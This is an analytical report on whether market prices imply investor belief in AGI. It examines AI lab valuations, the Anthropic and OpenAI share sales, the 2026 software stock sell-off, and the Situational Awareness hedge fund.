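Thinking Machines Lab no longer belongs to this group. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025, and investors valued it at $12 billion that July. It now sells tools that let businesses adapt AI models with their own data. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* puts its revenue at a few hundred million dollars a year or more.

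### From a price to a probability

Suppose a lab can either succeed or fail. An investor who is willing to pay today's price must expect the average result, after waiting, to provide the return they want:

price × (1 + r)^n = p × k × S + (1 − p) × F

- p is the chance of success, and S is what the whole company would then be worth.
- k is the fraction of the company that today's shareholders would still own after it had sold more shares to raise money.
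- F is the salvage value, meaning what today's shareholders would get back after a failure.
- r is the yearly return the investor wants, and n is the number of years they expect to wait.

Suppose a lab is valued at $32 billion and would be worth $3 trillion if it succeeded, which is twice Anthropic's value when it listed. In the simplest case, the lab is worth nothing if it fails, it sells no more shares, and the investor does not discount for the wait. Then $32 billion = p × $3 trillion, where p is the probability of success, so p is about 1.1%.

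For the other cases, the equation rearranges to:

p = (price × (1 + r)^n − F) ÷ (k × S − F)

| Assumption changed from the simplest case | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Success is worth $500 billion | 6.4% |
| Success is worth $30 trillion | 0.1% |
| Investors want 10% a year for six years | 1.9% |
| Investors want 20% a year for six years | 3.2% |
| Today's shareholders end up with half the company | 2.1% |
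| Failure leaves them $10 billion | 0.7% |
| $500 billion success, 20% a year and half the company | 38% |
| $30 trillion success, 10% a year and $10 billion after failure | 0.2% |

The implied odds depend most on how much a lab would be worth if it succeeded, which nobody knows. A lab that built AGI and had no serious rival might be worth more than any company in history. If several labs built it at about the same time and competed on price, each might be worth less than Anthropic is now.

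Venture investors often say they aim for returns of 30% a year or more, but using that target as the discount rate would count the risk of failure twice. They set such high targets partly because many start-ups fail, and the equation already includes failure through p.

Dilution matters more for AI labs than for most start-ups because they need so many chips. If Safe Superintelligence wants to keep increasing its computing power without revenue, it will have to keep selling shares.

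Even a precise value of p would not be the chance of AGI. For a lab whose success depends on AGI, p combines the chance that somebody builds AGI soon, the chance that this lab is the one to do it, and the chance that its shareholders keep the profits. Two investors with very different views can arrive at about the same number:

- AGI likely, this lab a long shot: 50% × 4% × 50% = 1%
- AGI unlikely, this lab the clear favourite: 5% × 40% × 50% = 1%

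A low implied probability is therefore compatible with a strong belief in AGI.

### Why the headline valuation can mislead

A lab's headline valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares. But venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which have rights that founders' and employees' ordinary shares lack. The most important is the liquidation preference, which repays investors before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold cheaply or closed.

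Suppose an investor pays $2 billion for one-sixteenth of a lab, valuing the lab at $32 billion. If the lab disappoints and a rival buys it for $4 billion, a one-sixteenth share would be $250 million, but the preference gives the investor the full $2 billion, provided no other investor has an equal or earlier claim. If the lab succeeds and lists on a stock exchange, preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones, so the investor owns one-sixteenth of a much more valuable company, before any dilution.

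This protection lowers the chance of success an investor needs. Without it, a $3 trillion success and a 10% annual return over six years implied a 1.9% chance. If the investor could count on getting the $2 billion back after any failure, the implied chance would be 0.8%. That assumption is extreme, since a failed lab may have spent all its money on chips by the time anyone makes an offer.

In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev used the terms in legal filings to value each class of shares separately at 135 American private companies with valuations above $1 billion. They found that headline valuations were on average 48% too high. If a $32 billion lab were overvalued by the same proportion, it would be worth about $22 billion, and the simplest estimate of its chance of success would fall from 1.1% to 0.7%.

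Investors may also expect a rival to buy the team. In March 2024 Microsoft paid the AI lab Inflection about $650 million to license its technology and hire most of its staff, and the money reportedly went towards repaying Inflection's investors. Safe Superintelligence turned down an offer from Meta, according to Globes. Discovery Loop raised about $28 million for each of its 43 employees, and large technology companies have offered more than that to hire single researchers, so its investors could hope to recover much of their money even if the research failed. This argument is weaker for Safe Superintelligence, whose $32 billion valuation comes to roughly $600 million per employee.

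### Investors who sell chips

AI labs buy Nvidia's chips, which gives Nvidia a reason to invest in them that has nothing to do with AGI. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) puts its investment in Safe Superintelligence at $5 billion, and Globes thinks the lab will probably repay Nvidia by buying its processors.

Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue after paying to make its products. If the lab spent the whole $5 billion on Nvidia chips, Nvidia would get back about $3.75 billion in gross profit, so its stake would have a net cost of $1.25 billion. It could then break even at a quarter of the odds an ordinary investor would need. This only works if the lab would not have bought the chips anyway and Nvidia could not have sold them to someone else. When chips are scarce, other customers would have bought them, so Nvidia's investment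 is closer to a real bet on the lab.

Nvidia may also have a large role in Thinking Machines' next round. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the lab was seeking $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, at a value of at least $40 billion before the new money. The details came from a briefing that Andreessen Horowitz, an existing backer, gave its own investors. The talks were continuing in early November, according to *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (孙, 2026).

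### Why optimists set the price of a private lab

An investor who thinks a listed company is overpriced can borrow its shares, sell them and buy them back later for less. Such short sales push the price down. Almost nobody can do this with a private lab, so a sceptic can only decline to invest.

Suppose 100 investment firms consider a lab that would be worth $3 trillion if it succeeded. Ninety of them think it has a 0.1% chance of success, which makes the lab worth $3 billion to them, and ten think it has a 1.1% chance, which makes it worth about $32 billion to them. The lab needs only $2 billion, so the ten optimists can provide all of it at their valuation. The firms' average estimate is 0.2%, but an outsider who works backwards from the valuation will get 1.1%.

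The optimists may be right. They may know the founders or have seen results that the others have not. But the price they paid reflects only the opinion of the few firms that invested, so outsiders can learn very little from it about what professional investors as a whole believe.

Many of these labs could also succeed without AGI. If Flapping Airplanes found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual data, it could sell the method to larger labs and might be worth $60 billion. A 10% chance of that would justify its $6 billion valuation, ignoring the time value of money. Discovery Loop could do well with software that designs better batteries or chips. Of the labs in the table, only Safe Superintelligence has a goal that clearly implies exceeding human ability, and even its investors might be satisfied with a popular chatbot.

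### OpenAI's latest valuation

OpenAI is already a large business, so investors know that people will pay for its products. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that the company received $11 billion from investors in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It could raise up to $9 billion more in the same round. It originally sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI secures $11 billion as valuation falls below target*.

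OpenAI's run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $50 billion at the end of September, 77% more than a year earlier. Investors were paying about $25 for each dollar of that revenue. By July, the company had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, over 13 times its September run-rate revenue. It plans to list its shares in 2027.

### Anthropic's flotation

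Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when they invested $65 billion. Its filing to go public then showed that third-quarter revenue was a little over twelve times what it had been a year before (a rise of 1,127%). Anthropic had put its run-rate revenue at just over $5 billion in August 2025, so by late 2026 revenue was probably around $60 billion a year.

Deutscher reports that Anthropic hoped for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but several of its investors thought that unrealistic, and one suggested closer to $1 trillion. Demand was stronger than they expected. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives the planned range as $70 to $78. On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it had promised but not yet issued.

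The share sale was the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's earlier that year, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. Early reports put the proceeds at $81 billion. Anthropic (2026) gives the final figures:

- The public bought 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, after the banks that ran the sale used their right to buy extra shares.
- Seven suppliers bought another 313 million shares privately for $26 billion, at the same price. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.
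- Existing shareholders sold only 24 million shares, for about $2 billion.

Suppliers thus provided more than a fifth of the $119.5 billion total, and may have been thinking partly about their own sales. Existing shareholders sold only a small amount, but this is weak evidence that they were confident, because companies going public often want most of the proceeds for themselves and forbid insiders to sell for several months.

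Anthropic told investors that it expected AI to be powerful. In a video for prospective shareholders, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that humanity could reach an "age of miracles" and solve ancient problems if AI was developed well. He also said that the company had to manage the risks carefully while running a viable business. But a buyer could ignore these claims and still want the shares for the company's revenue growth, or as insurance against losing income to AI.

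Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports a first closing price of $97.17, 17% above the issue price. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that this valued the company at almost $1.8 trillion, on a day when American share indices fell to their lowest in seven months. By 24 November, three trading days later, the shares had dropped below $83, more than 14% below their first close.

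The two sales together covered only about 8% of Anthropic's shares, so a fairly small group of buyers could set the price for the whole company, as with private labs. But sceptics can now bet against the company if they find shares to borrow.

### Whether revenue growth alone can support these prices

Suppose a buyer of Anthropic shares at $83 wants a return of 10% a year for five years. The company must then be worth about $2.4 trillion in 2031. If investors at that point pay $25 for each dollar of yearly profit, the company needs to earn $97 billion a year. The revenue this requires depends on its profit margin.

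| Profit kept from each dollar of revenue | Anthropic's revenue in 2031 | OpenAI's revenue in 2031 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | $242bn | $201bn | 32% |
| 25 cents | $387bn | $322bn | 45% |
| 10 cents | $966bn | $805bn | 74% |

The growth rates are the same for both companies because investors pay about $25 per dollar of revenue for each.

In the middle case, Anthropic would need to earn about as much as Alphabet did in 2025. Alphabet did that without AGI, though it would be extraordinary for a company as young as Anthropic. The sum is about 2.5% of what American employers pay their staff, and much of it could come from abroad. Growth of 45% a year is also well below either company's growth in the year to September.

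So revenue growth alone can support these prices if it continues and the profits are good, but both conditions are in doubt. OpenAI's sales barely changed in the two months to the end of November, while growth of 45% a year requires about 3% a month. OpenAI will also probably have to sell more shares to pay for its commitments. If that left today's shareholders with 80% of the company, the required growth would rise from 45% to 52% a year.

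Forecasts of total AI revenue vary too widely to settle the question. In the middle case, the two labs would together need about $709 billion in revenue in 2031, which is more than Mark Zandi expects the whole industry to earn in 2030 but less than a quarter of the UBS forecast.

Profit margins may be the most important assumption. If competition from cheap Chinese models cut the labs' profit to 10 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need more revenue than any company has ever had. An investor who expected such margins and still paid $83 would have to believe that AI could take over a very large amount of paid work, or plan to sell the shares to someone else.

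Thinking Machines' price is harder to justify by its sales. FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round* puts the lab's annualised revenue at the end of 2027 at a median of $360 million, and its chance of having one of the ten best models before 2028 at 6%. At a price of $40 billion, investors would be paying over $110 for each dollar of that revenue. By the same method as before, with a 25% margin, revenue would have to almost double every year for five years to justify that price. OpenAI has grown faster than that since 2024, so the price could be justified without AGI, but only by a success that FutureSearch seems to think unlikely.

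The earlier equation can also be used for Anthropic, with F as the value of its business if AGI never comes. Suppose AGI would make the company worth $10 trillion in today's money, and that without AGI it would be worth the $1 trillion that one shareholder suggested. The $1.5 trillion price then implies a 5.6% chance:

($1.5 trillion − $1 trillion) ÷ ($10 trillion − $1 trillion) = 5.6%

The implied probability of AGI falls to 3.4% if the business without AGI is worth $1.2 trillion, and to zero if it is worth $1.5 trillion. Ordinary disagreement about profit margins can change the valuation by this much, so the price may not be evidence that investors believe in AGI.

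On the same assumptions, the first closing price of $97.17 implies odds of 8.4%, so the implied odds fell by a third in three trading days. Investors are far more likely to have become more worried about technology shares in general than to have lowered their own odds of AGI by that much.

Anthropic's higher valuation than OpenAI's also suggests that investors were looking mainly at revenue. In September, Nvidia's chief executive said that OpenAI's model Astra was AGI. Two months later, investors valued OpenAI at $250 billion less than Anthropic. The difference was close to what the two companies' revenues would predict, although Anthropic's revenue is an estimate. If investors had been paying mostly for the chance of AGI, the two valuations would probably not have matched revenue so closely.

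## Do falling shares in firms exposed to AI show that investors expect AGI?

Falling shares in firms exposed to AI are weak evidence that investors expect AGI. In early 2026 investors sold shares in software companies, insurance brokers, wealth managers and other businesses whose work AI might take over. But they usually sold one industry at a time, often after someone launched an AI product aimed at it. By October they had bought software shares back, even though AI was still improving quickly.

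### The main falls

An early example is Chegg, an American company that sells homework help. In May 2023 it said it was losing new customers to ChatGPT, and its shares lost almost half their value in a day. Nav News reports that the shares had traded above $113 in early 2021 and were near $1 by April 2026. They had lost roughly three-quarters of their value before ChatGPT's release, partly because students had returned to classrooms after the pandemic. But customers did leave, and Chegg's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 49% lower than a year earlier.

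The falls of 2026 began after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, on 12 January. At the end of the month, Anthropic added eleven plug-ins for particular kinds of work. Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, reports that technology shares lost $285 billion in the 24 hours after a plug-in for legal tasks such as reviewing contracts debuted. Traders called the episode the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", meaning software that customers rent online, often for a fee per user. They feared that companies would use AI to build their own programs more cheaply. The S&P 500's software and services index fell more than 26% between late January and its low in April, according to Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*.

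*The AI Scare Trade Moves From Software to the Entire Economy* (Batra, 2026) describes how the selling spread to insurance brokers, wealth managers, commercial property and logistics in the second week of February. Zaruko's *The "AI Scare Trade"* lists falls of 9.85% for the insurance broker Arthur J. Gallagher, 7.5% for its rival Marsh, and 10% for Charles Schwab, which manages savings and investments. It links Schwab's fall to a tax-planning tool from Altruist. Batra blames the brokers' losses on a comparison tool from Insurify, while Zaruko blames an app from another start-up, Tuio, so even the trigger for their losses is uncertain.

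On Monday 23 February, three pieces of news arrived together. Over the weekend, a small research firm, Citrini Research, had published a story about AI wrecking the economy by 2028. President Trump was announcing new tariffs, at changing rates, after the Supreme Court ruled his earlier ones illegal. Anthropic was promoting Claude's ability to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks and insurers still use. IBM sells computers and services for such programs, and its shares had their largest one-day fall since 2000.

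### The Citrini scenario

Citrini's post, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", describes something close to AGI. It is written as a memo from June 2028, after AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) describes an "intelligence displacement spiral" in which companies lay people off, the former employees spend less, and other companies respond to weak sales by replacing more workers with AI. Households then struggle with their mortgages, and private credit funds take losses. In the story, unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls by 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026).

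Citrini described its memo as a "scenario, not a prediction", according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. The S&P 500 still fell by just over 1% on the Monday, and Fortune (2026) reports that software shares fell 3.82%. Only 27% of stocks rose, according to DePorre (2026). Shares in ServiceNow, DoorDash and American Express, all named in the memo, also fell. GMT8 Press reports that Citrini said it had not bet against them.

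The size of the fall gives a rough upper limit on how much investors raised their estimate of the scenario's probability. If the scenario would cut share prices by 38%, and the whole 1% fall came from that increase, their estimate rose by 1% ÷ 38%, or less than three percentage points. The true figure was probably lower, since Fortune attributes part of the fall to tariffs.

The memo also contained little new information, so some investors may have sold only because they expected others to. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the sell-off to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. The trading firm Citadel Securities responded to the memo with data showing that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year before.

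The Nasdaq-100 peaked in October 2026, the month when Citrini's imaginary crash begins, but investors explaining the real fall hardly mentioned mass unemployment.

### How an event study works

Researchers use event studies to separate a reaction to news from the ordinary movements of a share. They first estimate how the share usually moves with the market, using several months of earlier prices:

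normal return = α + β × market return

abnormal return = actual return − normal return

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. If β is 1.2, α is zero and the market falls 1%, the normal return is −1.2%. A share that falls 5% therefore has an abnormal return of −3.8%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days and compare the totals for firms that are more and less exposed to AI.

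An event study measures only a change in beliefs, so it can't detect an expectation of AGI that was already priced in. It also can't separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive on the same day.

### From good news to bad news

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, investors treated exposure to AI as an advantage. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, measured it in four steps:

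1. They had an AI model judge 19,265 work tasks, asking whether tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each one took without lowering its quality.
2. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation.
3. They used millions of employee profiles, from sites such as LinkedIn, to estimate which occupations each listed company employed.
4. They sorted the companies into five groups and compared the returns of the most and least exposed.

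Over the next two weeks, the most exposed group outperformed the least exposed by more than 0.4% a day, or about 5% in total. Mirova's *Generative AI and Firm Values* summarises a later version with 2,518 companies, in which analysts also expected faster long-term earnings growth at exposed companies. These companies later advertised fewer jobs, which suggests that investors had correctly expected them to save on wages. However, other news during the two weeks may also have affected share prices.

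IBM had the highest exposure score of the largest American companies in the 2023 study, but its record fall in 2026 came from a different kind of exposure. A company gains if AI does its employees' work more cheaply while customers keep paying the same price, but it loses if customers can use the AI themselves. Green, Li and Papanikolaou found in 2026 that companies whose products are easy to deliver digitally did worse than others when the Cowork plug-ins came out.

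The financial research firm Prometeia also found that share price reactions to AI news had changed. Its study of S&P 500 companies, reported in FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk*, added 13 AI events from May 2025 to February 2026 to an older sample. Shares in software and IT companies had done slightly better than normal after the earlier news but worse after the latest news, and shares in financial companies showed a similar reversal.

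In *The Gross Margin Paradox*, Sharma (2026) studied 135 online software companies in 18 countries after the plug-ins' release. Over the first five days, shares tended to fall more in companies with higher gross margins, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product. High margins usually reassure investors, but Sharma suggests that these companies' value may have rested on software that AI could copy.

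*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) tested how shares in 31 companies reacted to the COBOL news. Eight of the companies sold IT services, including maintaining old systems, sixteen were financial companies or their suppliers, and seven were large software and cloud companies used as the benchmark.

| Study | News | Companies | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Most exposed workforces minus least exposed | About +5% over two weeks |
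| Prometeia | AI events, 2022–2025 | S&P 500 software and IT | +0.37% on average |
| Prometeia | Latest AI events, to February 2026 | S&P 500 software and IT | −0.75% on average |
| Sharma | Cowork plug-ins, January 2026 | 135 online software companies | −21.31% on average |
| Gong | COBOL, 23–25 February 2026 | Eight IT service companies | −6.39% on average |
| Gong | COBOL, 23–25 February 2026 | Sixteen financial companies | −2.61% on average |

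Gong calls the results exploratory, and they are poor evidence about COBOL because almost all the losses came on 23 February. Banks and insurers also fell that day, though cheaper modernisation of old programs should have helped them, so their fall probably had more to do with the Citrini memo or tariffs. Over the next two days the IT service companies lost only another 0.92%, and the financial companies gained 0.26%. The benchmark companies were mostly in software, which was also falling, so the figures may understate the losses relative to the whole market.

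Some share price falls after AI news reflect competition between AI companies. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out, the largest losses were at rival laboratories. Investors had another supplier to consider, but no new evidence about how soon AI would do most office work.

### How a shorter life lowers a price

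A company's shares can fall a long way without any change in its current profits. Suppose a company earns $10 a year and investors discount future money at 8%. If they expect the profits to last for ever, the company is worth $10 ÷ 0.08 = $125. If they expect the profits to stop after n years, it is worth:

$125 × (1 − 1.08^−n)

| Expected life of the profits | Value | Fall from $125 |
|---|---|---|
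| For ever | $125 | None |
| 30 years | $113 | 10% |
| 15 years | $86 | 32% |
| 10 years | $67 | 46% |
| 5 years | $40 | 68% |

Growing companies would lose an even larger share of their value, because more of it comes from profits in the distant future. If profits grow by 4% a year, expecting a company to last 15 years instead of forever lowers its value by 57%.

A small risk of collapse each year could also explain the fall, without investors expecting the company to fail on a particular date. In the example with level profits, a 2.5% chance of collapse each year would lower the company's value by about 26%, which is close to the fall in software shares. A rise in the discount rate from 8% to 10.8% would lower it by about the same amount, and investors might demand that higher rate simply because they had become less sure about the future.

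None of these changes requires AGI. An investor who expects a software company to last another 15 years may think only that customers will eventually use coding tools to write their own accounting programs. AI could make that possible and still be unable to run a hospital or negotiate a merger.

### A narrow fear or a broad one

AGI would threaten most companies that sell office work, including consultants, brokers, advertising agencies and software makers. It would not necessarily hurt every company that employs office workers, because some would save more on wages than they lost in sales. How widely shares fall and how earnings forecasts change can help show whether investors fear AGI or something narrower.

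| | Prices fall but earnings forecasts hold | Earnings forecasts fall too |
|---|---|---|
| One industry | Investors fear that AI will replace its product in later years | Customers are already leaving |
| Most sellers of office work at once | Investors may expect AGI in later years | AI or a recession is already cutting sales |

Unlike Chegg, the software companies were not already losing customers. According to Jose, at the end of March, when their shares were near the low, analysts still expected the sector's earnings to grow 13.8% in 2026, and by October they expected 20.6%. Investors were paying less for each dollar of profit.

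Investors could still fear AGI even though forecasts for 2026 are stable. In the example with level profits, only $18 of the company's $125 value comes from the next two years. The other $107 comes from later profits, which AGI might destroy and which analysts forecast in less detail.

The breadth of the February falls is the best evidence that investors fear AGI. Within a few weeks they sold shares in software companies, publishers, brokers, wealth managers and property companies. In March, Bloomberg's *AI’s Threat to Entire Firms Is Driving the New Scare Trade* (2026) described a growing worry that AI would put whole companies out of business, not just their employees out of work.

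But these industries mostly fell one after another. Someone who expected AGI in a few years would already know that it threatened insurance brokers, and would not wait for a comparison tool before selling their shares. Investors who respond to each product separately are more likely to be asking which business AI can copy next. They may also have been selling in a hurry. Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that after a sudden shock investors have little time to sort winners from losers, so they sell whole baskets of similar shares. Shares in many firms could therefore fall even if investors were worried about only a few of them.

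Longer-run data also show little sign that investors were pricing in the replacement of office work generally. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how companies' shares moved in weeks when AI use rose, based on records from a service that offers over 400 models. Over five days around major model releases, shares that usually rose with AI use beat those that usually fell with it by 1.7%. The most negative exposures to AI use were in health and non-durable consumer goods, which are not obvious targets for AI that does office work. Existing measures of which occupations AI can automate explained less than 2% of the differences in exposure between occupations.

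Share prices did contain some information about jobs. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents and compared the results with 34.8 million job advertisements. In the six months after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, in September 2025, a company whose exposure to agents was one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in job advertisements. The effect was concentrated in junior jobs, and advertised wages did not fall. So investors seem to have identified companies where agents would replace some hiring, but AGI would probably have a far larger effect.

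### Whether the selling was overdone

By 6 October the software index was at its highest since November 2025, after its best quarter in six years. Jose attributes the recovery to strong earnings and partnerships with AI laboratories. *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that one software fund had risen 41% since April. *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (AI World, 2026) describes how the rebound also hurt a prominent hedge fund that had bet on AGI and against software.

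The index had to rise at least 35% to make up a 26% loss, but forecast earnings for 2026 had increased by only about 6%. Most of the recovery therefore came from investors again paying more for each dollar of profit, as they would if they expected software companies to last longer. If fear of AGI had caused the fall, it would be surprising for that fear to ease while AI was becoming much more capable.

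One explanation is that investors had come to see software companies as beneficiaries of AI. Adam Turnquist of LPL Financial told Jose that AI had been "more of an enabler" than a disruptor for many of them. Shares in cybersecurity companies did especially well, and several more than doubled during the year. An investor could hold this view and still expect AGI, if they thought it would reach customers through software those customers already used.

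During the sell-off, Dubach (2026) argued in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* that investors had treated hard-to-replace business systems like simple apps. Dubach also saw a contradiction in selling AI companies because their spending would not earn a return while selling software companies because AI would replace them. Both could happen if AI destroyed software profits and competition passed the savings on to customers, but investors would have to expect that very particular outcome.

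Cheaper software could also increase demand. The Economist's *Why software stocks like Salesforce, Workday, SAP and ServiceNow are getting pummelled* found that when prices of business software in America fell by 10%, spending on it rose by about 20%. Higher spending would be good for the industry as a whole, but the extra money could go to new companies instead of the ones whose shares fell.

Investors distinguished between software companies to some extent. The venture investor Tunguz found that shares in those with revenue growth above 20% had risen during the year, while shares in slower-growing ones had fallen, by 32% at Adobe and 57% at HubSpot. He saw no sign yet of lost revenue. But the consultancy Bain found some early damage, since a few software makers reported slower growth in the number of users as their customers became more efficient. A company that charges per user can lose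 revenue this way even if no customer leaves.

The recovery may not last. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres might make AI coding a bigger threat to traditional software companies. Another fall in software shares alone would be weak evidence that investors expect AGI. The evidence would be stronger if shares in consultancies, brokers and software makers all fell on the same day, after news of a general advance in AI rather than a product aimed at one of those industries.

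## Who has openly bet on AGI, and what happened to them?

A few professional investors have said publicly that they expect AGI soon and have invested accordingly. The best known is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose hedge fund, Situational Awareness, bought shares in companies that supply AI data centres and bet against software companies. The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, nearly collapsed in July, and was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. Others include the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the American fund manager ARK Invest, which have also had very large gains and losses. Together these investors control well under 1% of the world's professionally managed money.

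### An essay that became a hedge fund

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how to make superintelligent AI follow human values. OpenAI fired him in 2024, saying he had improperly disclosed internal information. Wallstreetcn reports that he denies this and says he was fired over a memo criticising the company's security.

In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that forecast AGI by 2027. He defined AGI as AI that could do all of his and his friends' work. This definition covers fewer jobs than the one used here, but it includes AI research. According to 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), he based the forecast on extending two trends. Each year, laboratories used about 3.2 times as much computing power, and better algorithms made each unit of it about 3.2 times as useful. Together, these gave a tenfold improvement a year, or a thousandfold in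 three years.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded eight of the essay's predictions in mid-2026. It found three on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, the prediction that open models would fade. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* adds that in the essay Aschenbrenner expected the US government to absorb the leading labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028. If that happened, the labs' shareholders might keep little of the profit, even if he was right about AGI.

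Aschenbrenner's fund made its first sale to investors on 1 November 2024, according to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a review of the firm's regulatory filings. Its early backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Fortune describes the fund as built around AGI. Aschenbrenner had no professional investing experience, but by October 2025 he managed more than $1.5 billion, according to *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* (Garfinkle, 2025). 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, reports that the fund had grown to nearly $40 billion by the end of June 2026.

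The fund's public description is much milder than the essay. On its website, Situational Awareness predicts that AI will drive world market returns over the next decade, which an investor could believe without expecting AGI.

### Buying whatever AI was short of

The fund looked for whatever was limiting the growth of AI. Data centres need processors, memory and electricity. Suppose processor makers can double their output in a year but memory makers need three years. Cloud companies then bid against one another for memory, and memory makers' profits rise sharply even though they sell only slightly more. An investor who spots the shortage early can earn more from shares in memory makers than from shares in processor makers.

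The fund changed its holdings as the shortages changed. 虎嗅网 lists the holdings in order as Nvidia, power, memory and, in 2026, the AI laboratories. The fund also shorted software and IT outsourcing companies, whose work it expected AI to take over.

The fund made a great deal of money on memory shares. It bought the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix at about 180,000 won a share, and the price later reached about 2.9 million, according to 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026). The shares then lost almost two-thirds of that gain, but they would still have been worth about six times what the fund paid.

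The table shows the fund's quarterly reports of its listed American holdings, with figures from Hedgetrace's *Situational Awareness LP*, *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), Wallstreetcn and 凤凰网.

| End of quarter | Reported total | Notable positions |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About $5.5bn | Options to buy Intel; Lumentum, which makes optical parts; bitcoin miners moving into AI |
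| March 2026 | $13.68bn | $8.46bn of options to sell chip shares; Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave |
| June 2026 | $20.24bn | About $11bn in the memory makers Micron and Sandisk; fewer options to sell Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD |
| September 2026 | $1.58bn | $441m of Sharon AI; options to buy Bloom Energy and Nebius |

### Why the reported holdings mislead

The totals come from Form 13F, which large managers must file with the US markets regulator within 45 days of the end of each quarter. It covers listed American shares and options on them, but not short sales, debt, private stakes or most foreign shares. The filing therefore omitted the fund's stake in Anthropic, which was still private in September, and its SK Hynix shares.

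Options distort the totals further because managers report the value of the shares an option covers. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for put options, which give it the right to sell $200 million of Nvidia shares at a fixed price. Its 13F would show $200 million, even though the fund spent only $10 million and gains if Nvidia falls.

*Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* describes a portfolio that more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. But without the $8.46 billion of puts, the total was $5.22 billion, slightly less than at the end of 2025. The newsletter writer Linas reads the puts as bets that chip shares will fall, but notes that the filing can't confirm this. The fund may also have bought them to protect its other holdings.

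Some reports mistook the drop in the fund's 13F total, from $20.24 billion in June to $1.58 billion in September, for an investment loss. Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, warned that the fund might not even be retreating. The fund did lose 65% that quarter, but its sale of about $16 billion of shares to the investment firm Citadel probably explains most of the drop. If few clients withdrew money, the fund still had about $14 billion at the end of September, and the 13F total was only about a tenth of that.

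### What borrowing does to a loss

An investor who borrows to buy shares must repay the whole loan even if the shares fall. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money and borrows $300 to buy $400 of shares, which is leverage of four times. If the shares fall by 25%, they are worth $300, and the fund owes all of it to the lender.

| Shares held for each $100 of capital | Capital left after a 25% fall | Fall that removes all the capital |
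|---|---|---|
| $100 | $75 | 100% |
| $160 | $60 | 62.5% |
| $200 | $50 | 50% |
| $400 | $0 | 25% |

Wallstreetcn reported that Situational Awareness had leverage of about four times. 晓静, citing Aschenbrenner's November letter to investors, gives much lower figures: for each $100 of capital, the fund owned about $160 of shares and had sold about $100 short.

The July loss fits the lower figures better. Faber (2026) reports in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* that four of the fund's largest holdings had each fallen by more than 35% that month. At four times leverage, a 35% fall would have cost the fund 140% of its capital. With $160 of shares per $100 of capital, it would have cost 56%. The fund actually lost 67%, and an average rise of 11% in the shares it had sold short would account for the other 11 points.

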